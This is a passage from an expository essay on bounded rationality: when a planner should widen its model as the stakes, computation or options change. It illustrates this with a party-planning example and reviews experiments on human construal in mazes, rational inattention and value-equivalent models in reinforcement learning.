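A much larger model may not lead to much better decisions. In the first row, the last ninety factors added raise the model's total value per unit of stakes by only about 5.5 percent. They are worth including because the stakes are a hundred times higher, but someone watching the planner's choices might hardly notice the difference.

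### Cheaper thinking

More computing power lowers only part of a factor's cost. If observing factor i costs o_i and modelling it takes k_i units of computation at price p, its threshold is

(o_i + p · k_i) / v_i

As computation gets cheaper, this threshold falls towards o_i / v_i but not below it. Suppose $4 of the $5 for learning the weather is a fee to the telephone service and $1 is the host's time. If she could think a thousand times faster, the threshold for learning the weather would fall only from $19 to about $15.50. The threshold for sharpening the chance of rain, which takes only thought, would fall from $220 to 22 cents. The two factors would then enter the model in the opposite order. A planner that gains computing power without better access to the world should widen its model mainly with factors it can work out from information it already has.

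If the program that checks every combination ran a thousand times faster, it could handle only about ten more two-valued factors, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Planners can often avoid this doubling by splitting a problem up. If humidity affects only the drinks and wind affects only the location, the host can solve two small problems instead of one big one. Her scope then depends on how well the problem divides as well as on how fast she thinks.

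### Fixed budgets and deadlines

In all of this, the planner can buy more thinking at a constant price. Often it can't. If a planner has a fixed amount of computation B, and modelling the set F uses k(F) of it, the planner's problem is to

maximize S · v(F) subject to k(F) ≤ B

Multiplying S by a hundred multiplies the value of every possible set by a hundred, so the best set stays the same, even if the factors interact. A host with only twenty free minutes can do two ten-minute refinements, whether the party is worth $1,000 or $1 million.

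When a planner has a limited computing budget, modelling one factor uses computation that could have gone to another. Raising the stakes of every decision makes both uses more valuable, but raising the stakes of only one decision is a reason to move computation to it. If the host has an hour to plan both a wedding and a weekday dinner, and only the wedding becomes more important, she should move some of her thinking from the dinner to the wedding, so that she models more factors for the wedding and fewer for the dinner.

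Whether computation has a fixed limit or a price can depend on how far ahead we look. Today a firm can use only the computers it already has, so higher stakes across all its decisions won't widen its models. By next year it can buy more machines, and the higher stakes will give it more reason to do so.

Gabaix gets a similar result without a budget. In the basic version of his sparse max, the penalty on attention, κ, is a fixed amount of utility. He points out that if we rescale utility so that every value doubles, κ should arguably double too. His scale-free version therefore sets κ in proportion to the total importance of the factors.

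In the drinks example with a linear cost of attention, the host gives guests, temperature and humidity weights of 0.90, 0.375 and 0. If the stakes rise a hundredfold and κ stays at 10, the weights become 0.999, 0.994 and 0.90, so she attends almost fully to all three. In the scale-free version, the weights don't change when the stakes rise, but a change in one factor can reduce the attention she gives another. If the typical deviation in the number of guests doubles from 5 to 10, κ rises from 10 to about 36, and she stops attending to the temperature, although it matters as much as before.

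Gabaix reserves the basic version for decisions that people think little about because they are small. The two versions make opposite predictions about a planner whose stakes all rise together. In his later survey, he draws the same contrast between models where attention depends on absolute importance and models where it depends on relative importance.

Getting richer can have the same effect as lowering the stakes. Whitmeyer considers a person with constant absolute risk aversion, who would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble however rich she was. Extra wealth shrinks all her utility differences by the same proportion, so information adds less to her utility. If she dislikes the effort of thinking, she should model less as she gets richer. But if she pays a forecaster instead, the utility of each dollar shrinks by that same proportion, so her scope stays the same.

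Deadlines limit time in the way a budget limits computation. The guests arrive at six however important the party is, so higher stakes don't give the host more time to think, though thinking faster would let her do more before then. Delay also does harm before a deadline, and this harm often grows with the stakes. If the time spent on a factor makes the outcome worse by d per unit of stakes, the factor is worth including only if

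S · (v_i − d) > c_i

When d is at least as large as v_i, the planner leaves the factor out, however high the stakes are. If waiting for the program's answer would harm the patient in intensive care more than the answer would help, waiting is still the worse choice when all the stakes rise in proportion.

A planner on a faster computer may spend less time thinking and still reach a better answer. In Horvitz and Breese's stopping formula, with a delay penalty of 0.04 per second, doubling the speed of improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the best thinking time from 9.2 seconds to 8.0 and raises the quality of the answer from 60 to 80 percent of perfect. Thinking time alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a planner takes into account.

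### When higher stakes remove factors

The result that raising the stakes never removes a factor from the scope depends on the factors not interacting. In the table of party refinements, learning the weather exactly makes the other four worthless, because the host would then go outdoors in the sun and indoors in the rain whatever else she learned. If perfect foresight of the weather costs $5, her best scope contains one factor whether the stakes are $20 or $1 million.

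Higher stakes can even shrink the model. Suppose the three independent forecasters, each right 80 percent of the time, cost $5 a call, and a perfect forecast costs $50. When the stakes are below $33, the host should call nobody. From $33 to $198 she should call one forecaster, and from $198 to $640 all three. Above $640, she should buy only the perfect forecast, which reduces her sources from three to one.

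What can't fall is the total value of what she knows. Let F be the best set at stakes S, and G the best set at higher stakes T. Since each is best at its own stakes,

S · v(F) − c(F) ≥ S · v(G) − c(G)

T · v(G) − c(G) ≥ T · v(F) − c(F)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the costs gives (T − S) · (v(G) − v(F)) ≥ 0, so G is worth at least as much as F per unit of stakes. This holds however the factors interact, as long as the costs stay fixed, but it does not determine which factors are in G or how many.

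Whitmeyer finds the same gap between the value of information and its content when planners can design their own information, for a broad class of information costs. If the world has only two possible states, a planner learns at least as much when the stakes rise. With three or more states, this is guaranteed only if information was worthless to the planner before. The planner never has to choose strictly less information, but it may learn different things and miss some of what it used to learn.

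People also speak of "higher stakes" when differences in utility don't all grow by the same factor. Suppose the party is now a wedding with rented silk furnishings, so that being outdoors in the rain scores −5 instead of 0, while the other scores stay the same. The host would now move outdoors only if the chance of rain were below 7 percent. Careful thought could bring her estimate anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, which can't change her plan. The value of refining her estimate therefore falls from 0.0227 to zero, even though rain would now do more harm. A perfect forecast is still worth 0.258.

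### New options

New options can also widen or narrow a model. Suppose the host can rent a hall that scores 0.9 in any weather. She takes the hall if she has no forecast, but with a forecast she moves outdoors when it's sunny and scores 1, which gives her 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.96 on average. The hall leaves her much better off, but it reduces the value of a forecast from 0.258 to 0.06. The other four refinements are worth nothing because none of them can change her plan, so she has much less to model.

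A tent in place of the hall would score 0.9 in rain but 0.4 in sun, when it would be stuffy. On her present beliefs it is worth 0.60, slightly less than the living room, so she wouldn't choose it today. But a perfect forecast would now be worth 0.35, because she could use the tent in rain and the garden in sun.

| What the host does for $5 | Threshold without a new option | With the tent | With the hall |
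|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the weather exactly | $19 | $14 | $83 |
| Sharpens the chance of rain | $220 | $176 | never |
| Sharpens her preferences about being indoors | $1,125 | $1,125 | never |

Whitmeyer gives the exact condition that separates these cases. Adding a single option never lowers the value of any kind of information, for any starting belief, if and only if the same old option was previously best at all the beliefs where the new one is now best. The tent meets this condition because it is best when the chance of rain is above 42.5 percent, where the host would otherwise have stayed indoors. The hall fails it because it is best above 10 percent, a range that includes some beliefs at which she would have gone outdoors as well as all of those at which she would have stayed in.

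His own example is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. At first she can either do nothing or put on a cast. Surgery is best only when she is confident that the bone is out of place, and adding it as an option never makes information less valuable. Stretching exercises are a compromise, and they become the best choice for some beliefs that would have led her to do nothing and some that would have led her to use a cast. If she was undecided between those two options, any hint could have helped her, but with the exercises available, a weak hint is worthless because she prescribes them either way.

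That condition covers all possible beliefs, but the host has only one set of beliefs today, so she can use an easier test. If new options don't change what she would do now, they can't lower the value of anything she might learn, because her expected score without information stays the same and the score she can expect after learning something can't fall. The tent passes this test. The hall fails it because it would become her new first choice, and an option that does that can raise or lower the value of information.

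Losing options usually makes information less valuable, but losing the hall would raise the value of foresight back to 0.258. Whitmeyer shows that, for typical beliefs, losing options can increase the value of every kind of information only when the planner falls back on an option that is no better than its previous choice in any state. The living room is such an option because the hall is better in both rain and sun.

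De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, shows that one decision makes every kind of information at least as valuable as a second decision does if and only if it is equivalent to facing the second decision together with a separate third one and adding the two payoffs. Adding the tent meets this condition. It is like keeping the original choice and also being free to accept or refuse a bet that gains 0.23 if it rains and loses 0.17 if it's sunny. Those numbers are the tent's score minus the living room's in each kind of weather. Adding the hall is not equivalent to adding a separate decision in this way.

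A planner with more decisions to make has a more reliable reason to gather information than one with more options for a single decision. If the host must also choose between ice cream, which adds 0.1 in the sun, and soup, which adds 0.1 in the rain, foresight is worth another 0.04 wherever she holds the party. With the hall, this raises the value of foresight from 0.06 to 0.10 and lowers its threshold from $83 to $50.

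New options also add factors to consider. The host had no reason to ask how well the tent's pegs hold in soft ground until she heard of the tent, and with the hall she has to consider whether someone else has booked it. Whether an option widens or narrows her scope overall depends on how many new questions it raises and how many old ones it settles.

### Too little data

Modelling a factor can make decisions worse if the planner knows too little about its effect. Suppose the host uses past parties to estimate how each factor changes the number of bottles needed, and that unrelated influences typically raise or lower that number by 10. Estimating one effect from n parties adds an average squared error of about 100/n to later orders. Leaving the factor out adds the variance it accounts for, which is 100 for guests, 16 for temperature and 1 for humidity. She therefore needs data from more than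 about six parties before modelling temperature improves her orders, and from more than about a hundred before modelling humidity does.

Higher stakes don't change this comparison, because they multiply both errors equally. A planner with data from ten parties shouldn't include humidity just because the next party is more important, though the higher stakes may justify paying for better data.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the host treats her estimates as exact. An ideal agent would allow for their uncertainty and give humidity very little influence until there was more evidence.

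Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show the same problem with looking ahead. Their agents learn a model from data and then follow the plan that would be best if the model were right. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, with each step into the future multiplying a reward by γ once more. As a rule of thumb, the planner looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The task has its own discount factor g, which determines how well the agent really does, but the agent can plan with a lower one. When the rewards are known and never negative, the loss from doing so is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

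M · (g − γ) / ((1 − g)(1 − γ)) + 2M / (1 − γ)² · √(ln(2 · s · a · P / δ) / 2n)

Here M is the largest reward, s and a are the numbers of situations and actions, n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each situation, and P is the number of plans that would be best under at least one way the world might work. The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as γ rises towards g. The second is the loss from trusting an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ, partly because P does. With ten situations and two actions, P can be as low as 1 when γ is 0 and is at least 256, out of 1,024 possible plans, when γ is close to 1. More data shrinks only the second term, so the best horizon gets longer as data accumulates.

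They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with ten situations and two actions, and set g to 0.99. The agents learned their models from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. On average, the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65, which corresponds to looking less than three steps ahead, compared with 100 steps for g. Planning took very little computation in tasks this small, so the shorter horizon was better only because the models were inaccurate.

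Another experiment varied computing power instead. The program had an accurate simulator for a benchmark task called RockSample, but the task was too large to solve exactly, so the program sampled possible futures. An intermediate search depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. With few samples, searching deeper made the results worse.

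A planner can use its data to choose a horizon. Jiang and colleagues had agents learn a model from part of their data and test the resulting plans on the rest, and this came close to the best fixed horizon at every amount of data. They warn that the test can be biased towards short-sighted plans when little data is held back for it. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each situation, based on how much the model's errors build up around it. Agents using this method learned significantly more efficiently than the baselines, both model-based and model-free.

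In some tasks, a planner with plenty of data and computing power could still reasonably leave out the distant future. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study planners with accurate models. They identify features of a task's rewards, and of how one situation leads to the next, that limit the loss from planning only a short way ahead.

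### Predicting another planner's scope

To predict how a planner's model will grow as the stakes rise, an outside observer needs to know the stakes at which each omitted factor becomes worth modelling. The planner's present behaviour reveals little about these thresholds. If the host ignores a factor that costs $5 to model when planning a $1,000 party, the observer can infer only that she values modelling it at no more than 0.005 per unit of stakes. This applies to the porch, splitting rain, and a power cut that would be equally bad everywhere. The porch becomes worth modelling at $4,370 and splitting rain at $6,000, but the power cut never does. Watching her plan a $5,000 party would therefore let the observer distinguish the porch from the other two, but not those two from each other.

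Experiments of this kind can't show that a factor has exactly zero value to the planner, because its threshold might lie just above the highest stakes tested. An observer can show this with a causal diagram if they know that the diagram is correct and that the planner's options won't change.

The number of factors a planner models is also a poor guide to the size of its model at other stakes. If the value of successive factors falls at different rates for two planners, their models can be similar in size at low stakes and very different in size at high stakes.

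Even an observer who knows every threshold must also know whether the planner faces a penalty for each computation or a fixed limit on computation. A new option may be the hardest change to foresee, because the availability of a single hall can make a forecast, a porch and a careful estimate of the chance of rain irrelevant all at once. If the observer knows only that all the stakes will rise in proportion while the options, beliefs and computation penalties stay fixed, they can predict that the planner's model will be worth at least as much per unit of stakes as before, but not what the model will contain.

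## What experiments show about people

A planner's actions reveal little about what its model contains. When the planner is a person, researchers can also test what she remembers of a problem just after solving it, or hide the parts of the problem and record which ones she uncovers. These methods suggest that people plan with small models and mostly leave out what doesn't matter. Researchers disagree about how people arrive at these models, and have much less evidence about what happens when the stakes rise.

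### Seven obstacles in a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use "construal" for the simplified representation of a task that a person plans with. Their participants used the arrow keys to move a blue dot to a goal on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles that differed between mazes. In the first experiment, participants could see the whole maze, so they only had to decide which obstacles to take into account.

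The theory, value-guided construal, is that people choose the construal c with the highest value of representation:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the plan that would be best if the obstacles in c were the only ones, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. Each step walked and each obstacle modelled lowers a construal's score by 1. Suppose the quickest route takes 14 steps and can be found by modelling three obstacles. That construal scores −14 − 3 = −17. Modelling all seven obstacles gives the same route but scores −14 − 7 = −21. A construal that leaves out an obstacle blocking the route scores worse than either if someone following the plan walks into that obstacle and gets stuck.

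Ho and colleagues' model applies the inclusion rule to groups of factors, holding the stakes fixed and assuming that every factor takes the same effort to include. Seven obstacles allow only 128 construals, so they had a computer evaluate all of them, which accounts for any interactions between obstacles. They assume only that people are more likely to use better construals, not that people try them all, and from this they calculate how likely people are to attend to each obstacle.

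In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The researchers used the theory to predict which of the 84 obstacles people would include and which they would ignore. These predictions matched people's ratings well, with an effect usually considered large.

People may have noticed obstacles while moving instead of while planning. So in another experiment with 162 people, the obstacles vanished after the first step, and on half the trials the questions came after only two steps. The theory still predicted the ratings. People may also be poor judges of their own awareness, so the researchers tested memory as well. They built "critical" mazes, in which some obstacles mattered to the choice of route but lay far from it. After each maze, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to choose the real one. They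 were more accurate and more confident about the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include.

Ho and colleagues tested whether those obstacles were simply easier to remember. They showed the same patterns to new participants who were watching for a red dot and had no route to plan. Others followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a route an earlier participant had taken. How well these groups remembered the obstacles accounted for some of the original results, but value-guided construal still explained part of the rest.

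In a third kind of test, obstacles stayed hidden until the participant pointed at them with the mouse. In two such experiments, with 167 and 179 people, the theory predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they looked at them.

The researchers also considered ten other predictors. People might remember an obstacle because it was near their route, for example, or because they had imagined routes that ran into it. When the researchers combined all the predictors in one statistical model and removed them one at a time, distance from the route mattered most in the first two experiments, and value-guided construal came second. The order reversed in the critical mazes. There, removing value-guided construal from the model of recall accuracy worsened its fit by 112 points on a standard scale, compared with 6 for the next most useful predictor.

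People seem to attend to what matters for their plans. The evidence that they strike the best balance between detail and effort is weaker, because the penalty of one step for each obstacle they consider is an assumption. None of the experiments varied that penalty or the stakes, and Ho and colleagues leave open how the time and computation required affect what people include.

Habit may also affect what people include when they model a task. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add a bias term to the theory, so that a person's chance of choosing a construal (a simplified model of the task) depends on its value plus a learned tendency to notice or ignore certain things. Someone who has mostly driven in southern California, for example, may ignore ice. In one example, a simulated driver with a moderate bias against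 noticing ice drives over one icy patch but avoids another. A driver with a bias ten times as strong drives over both and risks hitting parked cars. If such a bias has a fixed strength, high enough stakes would overcome it. Because the drivers are simulated, these results show only what the theory implies.

### Building the model while using it

A planner needs the full model to score a construal exactly. The same regress arises whenever it tries to value a factor before modelling it. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that people avoid this regress by never scoring construals.

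In the just-in-time model, a person starts with only the dot, the goal and the central cross in mind, and plans a route as if nothing else were there.

1. **Simulate.** She follows the route in her imagination, one square at a time.
2. **Look ahead.** Before each step, she checks the next square against the maze in front of her.
3. **Encode.** If an obstacle is in the way, she adds it to her model and plans a new route from where she is.
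4. **Forget.** Obstacles that she hasn't needed for a while may drop out again.

When the imagined dot reaches the goal, whatever remains in her model is her construal. A parameter γ controls the forgetting, and at zero she forgets nothing. (The printed formula makes the chance of forgetting an obstacle proportional to t^(−γ), where t is the number of steps since she added it. That chance falls over time, although the text describes the reverse, so the formula presumably gives the chance of remembering.)

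The just-in-time theory and value-guided construal differ on two kinds of obstacle. If an obstacle would block a good route but the person happens to imagine a different route, value-guided construal includes the obstacle in her model and the just-in-time theory does not. If she runs into an obstacle on the route she imagines, the just-in-time theory includes it even when it makes no difference to the result, in which case value-guided construal leaves it out.

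Chen and colleagues tested both theories on the data from the maze experiments. In the recall test, people's memory correlated at 0.95 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at 0.93 with those of value-guided construal. The two sets of predictions also correlated at 0.95 with each other, so this test barely distinguishes the theories. The just-in-time model had a clearer advantage in the mouse experiments, with correlations of 0.88 versus 0.65 in the original mazes and 0.95 versus 0.74 in the critical ones.

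The mouse results need careful interpretation. Participants couldn't see an obstacle until they pointed at it, so they had to uncover it to find out whether it was relevant. This favors a theory in which people discover obstacles along the way, because such a theory is partly about search. Uncovering an obstacle also doesn't show that someone then used it in planning.

### Bumpers that make no difference

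Chen and colleagues then had people predict, in a new task, where a ball would land after falling through an array of fixed bumpers. After some predictions, participants saw one bumper in its true position and in a slightly shifted one, and had to say which was right. With 220 recruits, the just-in-time model again did a little better than value-guided construal. The best-fitting value of γ was zero, so this experiment does not support the forgetting step.

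A smaller experiment with 50 people tested the theories directly against each other. Participants predicted which of five bins the ball would land in. In some scenes, the ball was certain to hit a particular bumper but would almost always have landed in the same bin without it, so the bumper was almost irrelevant to the prediction. In other scenes, the ball had only about an even chance of hitting a bumper, but hitting it would change the bin.

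People had better memory for the bumper that the ball was sure to hit than for the one that could change the answer. The just-in-time model predicts this result, whereas value-guided construal predicts that people will remember the bumper that could change the answer and ignore the other because it has no effect on the answer.

| Test | Just-in-time model | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
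| Uncovering obstacles, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovering obstacles, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Recall of bumpers | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recall of bumpers, scenes built to separate the theories | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The numbers are correlations between predictions and behaviour, taken across obstacles or bumpers.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that people simply remembered whatever caught their eye. Another 100 recruits saw pairs of scenes containing a teleporter, which moved the ball from its entrance to its exit. The scenes in a pair looked almost the same, but the entrance and exit had changed places, so the ball hit different bumpers. People recalled a bumper correctly 69 percent of the time when the ball had hit it, and did no better than chance when the ball had missed it.

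People seem to include factors in their models that have almost no value to the decision. This may not violate the inclusion rule, because screening out a factor also takes effort. To discover that a bumper makes no difference, a person would have to imagine the fall with it and without it, which is more work than just including it. When that effort is counted, letting in a few worthless factors can be better than screening for them.

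On the just-in-time account, the stakes could affect what enters the model only indirectly, if people run more simulations when more is at stake. If one imagined fall in ten hits a certain bumper, a person who imagines a single fall has a 10 percent chance of including that bumper in the model, and a person who imagines ten independent falls has about a 65 percent chance. More thinking would then add more to the model, but only things that lie along the paths the person imagines.

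### When a full model takes less work

Chen and colleagues also asked which way of planning is most efficient. They generated 40 random mazes with five to ten objects each and scored every method by

V = E[U] − α · (computation) − β · (representation)

where U is minus the length of the route, computation is the number of positions the search examines, and representation is the number of objects in the model. α and β are the prices of computation and representation. They compared the just-in-time model with value-guided construal, a full model containing every object, and a model containing a random selection.

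The just-in-time model scored highest for most combinations of penalties on computation and representation, and on average it included fewer objects than value-guided construal did. Value-guided construal scored highest only when there was no penalty on computation and the penalty on representation was small. The comparison is somewhat unfair to value-guided construal, since Ho and colleagues never proposed trying every construal as a practical method.

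When computation took a lot of effort and representation took little, the full model worked best. This is probably because a just-in-time planner has to search again each time it runs into something, while a planner that starts with every object in its model searches once. Leaving objects out can therefore take more computation than including them, even though bigger models usually seem better suited to planners that can compute easily.

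Much of the just-in-time model's efficiency comes from the tasks. An obstacle affects the dot only when the two are close together, so a glance at the next square is enough to find it. The whole scene also stays in view while people plan, so they can look up anything they left out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and add that their scenes are static, with one object to follow and at most a handful of others that matter. They suggest that similar local searches might work in imagination or memory. For the host, that might mean picturing her guests walking onto the lawn and remembering that it is soggy. But she could not learn next week's weather this way, because she cannot see or remember it.

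### How far ahead people plan

How many steps someone looks ahead is also part of the scope of her model. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, cite older studies in which top chess players looked between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, though grandmasters averaged 13.8 in another study. They also cite a large recent study in which game players planned further ahead as they became more expert, up to a ceiling.

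Their own experiment tested whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Participants had to trace a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. A planner that always went to the nearest gem could solve some of the problems. In others it would reach a dead end, and solving them required considering up to eight gems at once. The researchers compared each person's path, up to the first time the person turned back, with the paths of eight programs that looked between one and eight gems ahead.

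For each group of problems, the program that most often matched people best was the one that planned only as far ahead as the problems required. People therefore seem to plan further when they have to, although their choices also became more erratic on the deeper problems. It's unclear how they know the right depth in advance. They might judge it from a first impression of the grid, or plan a short way and extend the plan until it works. The analysis covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 of the 90 problems, and they may have been unusually keen planners.

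This experiment varied the stakes. On half the problems the gems were red and points counted double, but people's planning depth followed the same pattern on both halves. The inclusion rule also predicts little change here, so the result doesn't show that stakes have no effect on scope. Once a plan covering five gems solves the problem, considering a sixth adds nothing, whatever the stakes. Points also depended on the time left, so doubling them doubled the loss from thinking for longer. Only the mental effort of planning stayed the same, which gives people just a small reason to plan further for red gems.

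In another game, players guide a spider across a web of circles, each hiding a gain or a loss. Before moving, they can click on circles to reveal their values, but must wait three seconds after each click. In one version, 95 players scored about one point per round less than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and about five points more than random clicking. When the largest gains and losses were at the far ends of the paths, players learned to look there first.

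The wait was the same for everyone, so the researchers inferred how much each player minded it from how often they clicked. Players who clicked more also spread their clicks more widely instead of concentrating on the path that looked best so far. An ideal planner also spreads its computations more widely when each one carries a smaller penalty. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from differences between people, because the experiment did not vary the wait for any one player.

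### Raising the stakes

Many experiments on the value of thinking measure how hard or how long people think. For example, *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* is about how long players take to choose a move, not which features of the position they consider.

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) showed subjects a screen of red and blue balls and had them choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. There was no time limit, so subjects could always choose correctly if they made the effort to count the balls, but they often didn't.

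In one of Dean and Neligh's experiments, only the reward for a correct choice changed. A subject who allocates her attention sensibly should be at least as accurate when the reward is larger, for the same reason that the total value of what a planner knows can't fall as the stakes rise. They found that 81 percent of subjects showed no significant violation of either this condition or a second one, which requires people to make good use of what they learn. They admit the test is undemanding, since a subject whose accuracy never changed would pass it.

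A stricter test uses rational inattention theory with the entropy penalty, which predicts that when two states are equally likely, doubling the reward squares the odds of a correct choice. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time, at odds of 3 to 1, should improve to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Dean and Neligh found that people typically responded less than the theory predicts, and that they differed widely in how much effort attention seemed to take.

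Dean and Neligh also tested whether adding an option can make people choose an old one more often. This can happen if attention responds to incentives, but not in theories where attention is fixed. Suppose a perfect forecast costs the host $300. Without the tent, the forecast is worth $258 to her, so she doesn't buy it and always stays indoors. With the tent, it is worth $350, so she buys it and moves to the garden on sunny days, which means the tent has made a garden party more likely. In an experiment with this structure, subjects chose an old option more often after a new one appeared. This is good evidence that new options can lead people to learn more, at least about a variable that is already in front of them.

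Data from shops come closer to showing which factors people leave out. Gabaix's survey of research on inattention puts estimates from many markets on a scale from 0 (ignoring part of a price) to 1 (fully accounting for it). The average is about 0.44, and attention tends to be higher where the neglected part is a larger share of the price. These comparisons mix different goods, buyers and methods, so they can't isolate the effect of stakes. But the survey includes an experiment by Dmitry Taubinsky and Alex Rees-Jones that varied the size of a sales tax for online shoppers. On average, shoppers reacted to the ordinary tax as if it were 25 percent of its real size, and to a tax three times as large as if it were 48 percent of its real size.

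Attention therefore rose, but by less than the sparse max would suggest. In that model, tripling a factor's size multiplies its importance by nine. A shopper's weight of 0.25 should then rise to 0.92 if the penalty on attention is linear, or to 0.75 if it is quadratic. An average over different shoppers need not follow either formula exactly. The experiment also enlarged one factor rather than everything at stake in the decision.

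Benjamin Enke and colleagues raised the stakes much further, in experiments with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some students earned nothing extra for a correct answer, some could earn an ordinary laboratory payment, and some could earn more than a month's income. The experiments used questions that people often get wrong in predictable ways. One of the mistakes was base-rate neglect, which means judging how likely something is from the latest evidence while ignoring how common it was to begin with.

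When a month's income was at stake, students took about 40 percent longer to answer, but their answers improved very little or not at all. In base-rate neglect, people leave a relevant factor out of their model, even though the question states it. If the students had left it out to save effort, stakes that high should have led them to include it. More likely, they didn't realise that it mattered. Whatever the stakes, people leave out a factor they think has no value, so they spend the extra time working harder on the same model.

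Practice might reduce base-rate neglect more than money does. When Dean and Neligh varied the starting probabilities in their task, they found little sign of such neglect. Their subjects faced the same simple problem many times, so they may have learned that the starting probabilities mattered. But the tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

None of these experiments multiplies all the stakes of a decision and then checks which of many possible factors people have in mind. The existing mazes wouldn't be ideal for this test. In the theory of value-guided construal, a plan that runs into an unmodelled obstacle can stay stuck there and lose the equivalent of dozens of steps. Modelling an obstacle therefore tends to save either nothing or far more than the one-step penalty for modelling it, so doubling the stakes would change few of the theory's predictions.

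In a better maze, overlooking an obstacle would lead to only a short detour, for example of one, two or four steps. Suppose the effort of modelling an obstacle equals the value of three steps at normal pay. If people follow the inclusion rule, they should remember only the four-step obstacle at normal pay. They should add the two-step obstacle when the value of each step doubles, and the one-step obstacle when it quadruples. If they build their models just in time, what they remember should depend on which obstacles their imagined routes run into, regardless of detour size.

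## What AI systems model and investigate

Researchers can only infer a person's model of a problem from what she remembers or where she points a mouse. With an AI system, they can choose what it learns to predict, set it thousands of different goals, and count every word of its reasoning. The results suggest that how much of the world a system models depends largely on how many different tasks it has to do well. There is less evidence on whether language models use reasoning, questions and searches where they would help most.

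### Models that only have to predict value

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Some of these programs also learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Programmers usually train the model to predict what happens next as accurately as possible, so it also learns about things that don't affect the reward. For example, a model that learns from a car's camera may use much of its capacity to predict how the clouds will look.

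Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a model only by the calculations that the planner will do with it. A planning program repeatedly works out

r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)]

This is the reward for taking action a in situation s, plus the average value of the next situation, s′, discounted by γ. The function v gives every situation a value. Two models are value-equivalent for a given set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and value functions if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every policy and value function in the set.

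Suppose the true chances are 0.6 for sun, 0.2 for drizzle and 0.2 for a downpour, and every score the host cares about is the same in both kinds of rain. A model that gives drizzle a 0.4 chance and a downpour zero is then value-equivalent to the true one. It is badly wrong about which kind of rain to expect, but it will never lead her to choose the wrong location.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of adequate models. If a program must plan correctly for every policy and every value function, only a perfect model will do. They also show how quickly the set shrinks. With s situations and a actions, the set of adequate models has at most

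s · (s · a − m · k)

dimensions, where m is the number of independent policies and k is the number of independent value functions. With ten situations, four actions and policies that cover all four actions, each new function lowers this limit by 40, and ten functions leave only the true model. But a value function adds no new demands if it is a weighted sum of functions that the model already handles. If the host's model correctly predicts how much her guests will enjoy themselves and how much her lawn will suffer, she can plan for any mix of the two without learning more about the weather.

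Trying to predict everything can also make a limited program worse at planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model that best fits the observed data may not be value-equivalent, even when the program could have represented one that is.

The best-known program of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games. Its model predicted rewards, the value of positions and which moves were promising. DeepMind didn't train the model to reproduce the board or the screen, so it could leave out anything that didn't affect those predictions. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence underlies the success of MuZero and several similar programs.

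An agent may be too limited to learn even a value-equivalent model. In *Deciding What to Model* (2022), Arumugam and Van Roy let it settle for an approximate one. They use rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that works out how far one can compress a message if some errors are acceptable. The problem is to find

R(D) = min I(W; M), with average d(W, M) ≤ D

Here W is the true environment, M is the simplified model, and I(W; M) is how much information M contains about W. The function d measures how far M's predictions of value are from the truth, and D is the largest average error the agent will accept. The agent can look for either the simplest model within a tolerated loss or the best model within a limit on its capacity.

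The party example is a rough analogy. To choose the right location every time, the host needs about 0.97 bits of information about the weather. If she is willing to lose 0.258 on average, she needs none, because a perfect forecast is worth only that much to her. Between those extremes, she can give up some performance for a simpler model. Arumugam and Van Roy prove guarantees for learning agents that make this trade, but report no experiments.

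*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relaxes the requirement in another way. The model has to get the long-run value of each policy right, but not every intermediate calculation. Several models can meet this condition even when it covers every possible policy. So a program with one fixed source of reward can plan perfectly using a model that leaves things out.

The omissions can do harm when the task changes. Suppose the host now distinguishes the two kinds of rain in her scores and considers the porch. Her model, which rules out a downpour, gives the porch 0.654 and outdoors 0.64, so she chooses the porch. The porch's true value is 0.614, compared with 0.62 for outdoors, so she loses only 0.006 this time. But if she uses the same model to decide whether to protect her cellar from flooding, she will leave it unprotected against a downpour with a one-in-five chance of happening, a risk she can't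 detect from the model's perfect record at choosing locations.

### What a general agent has to know

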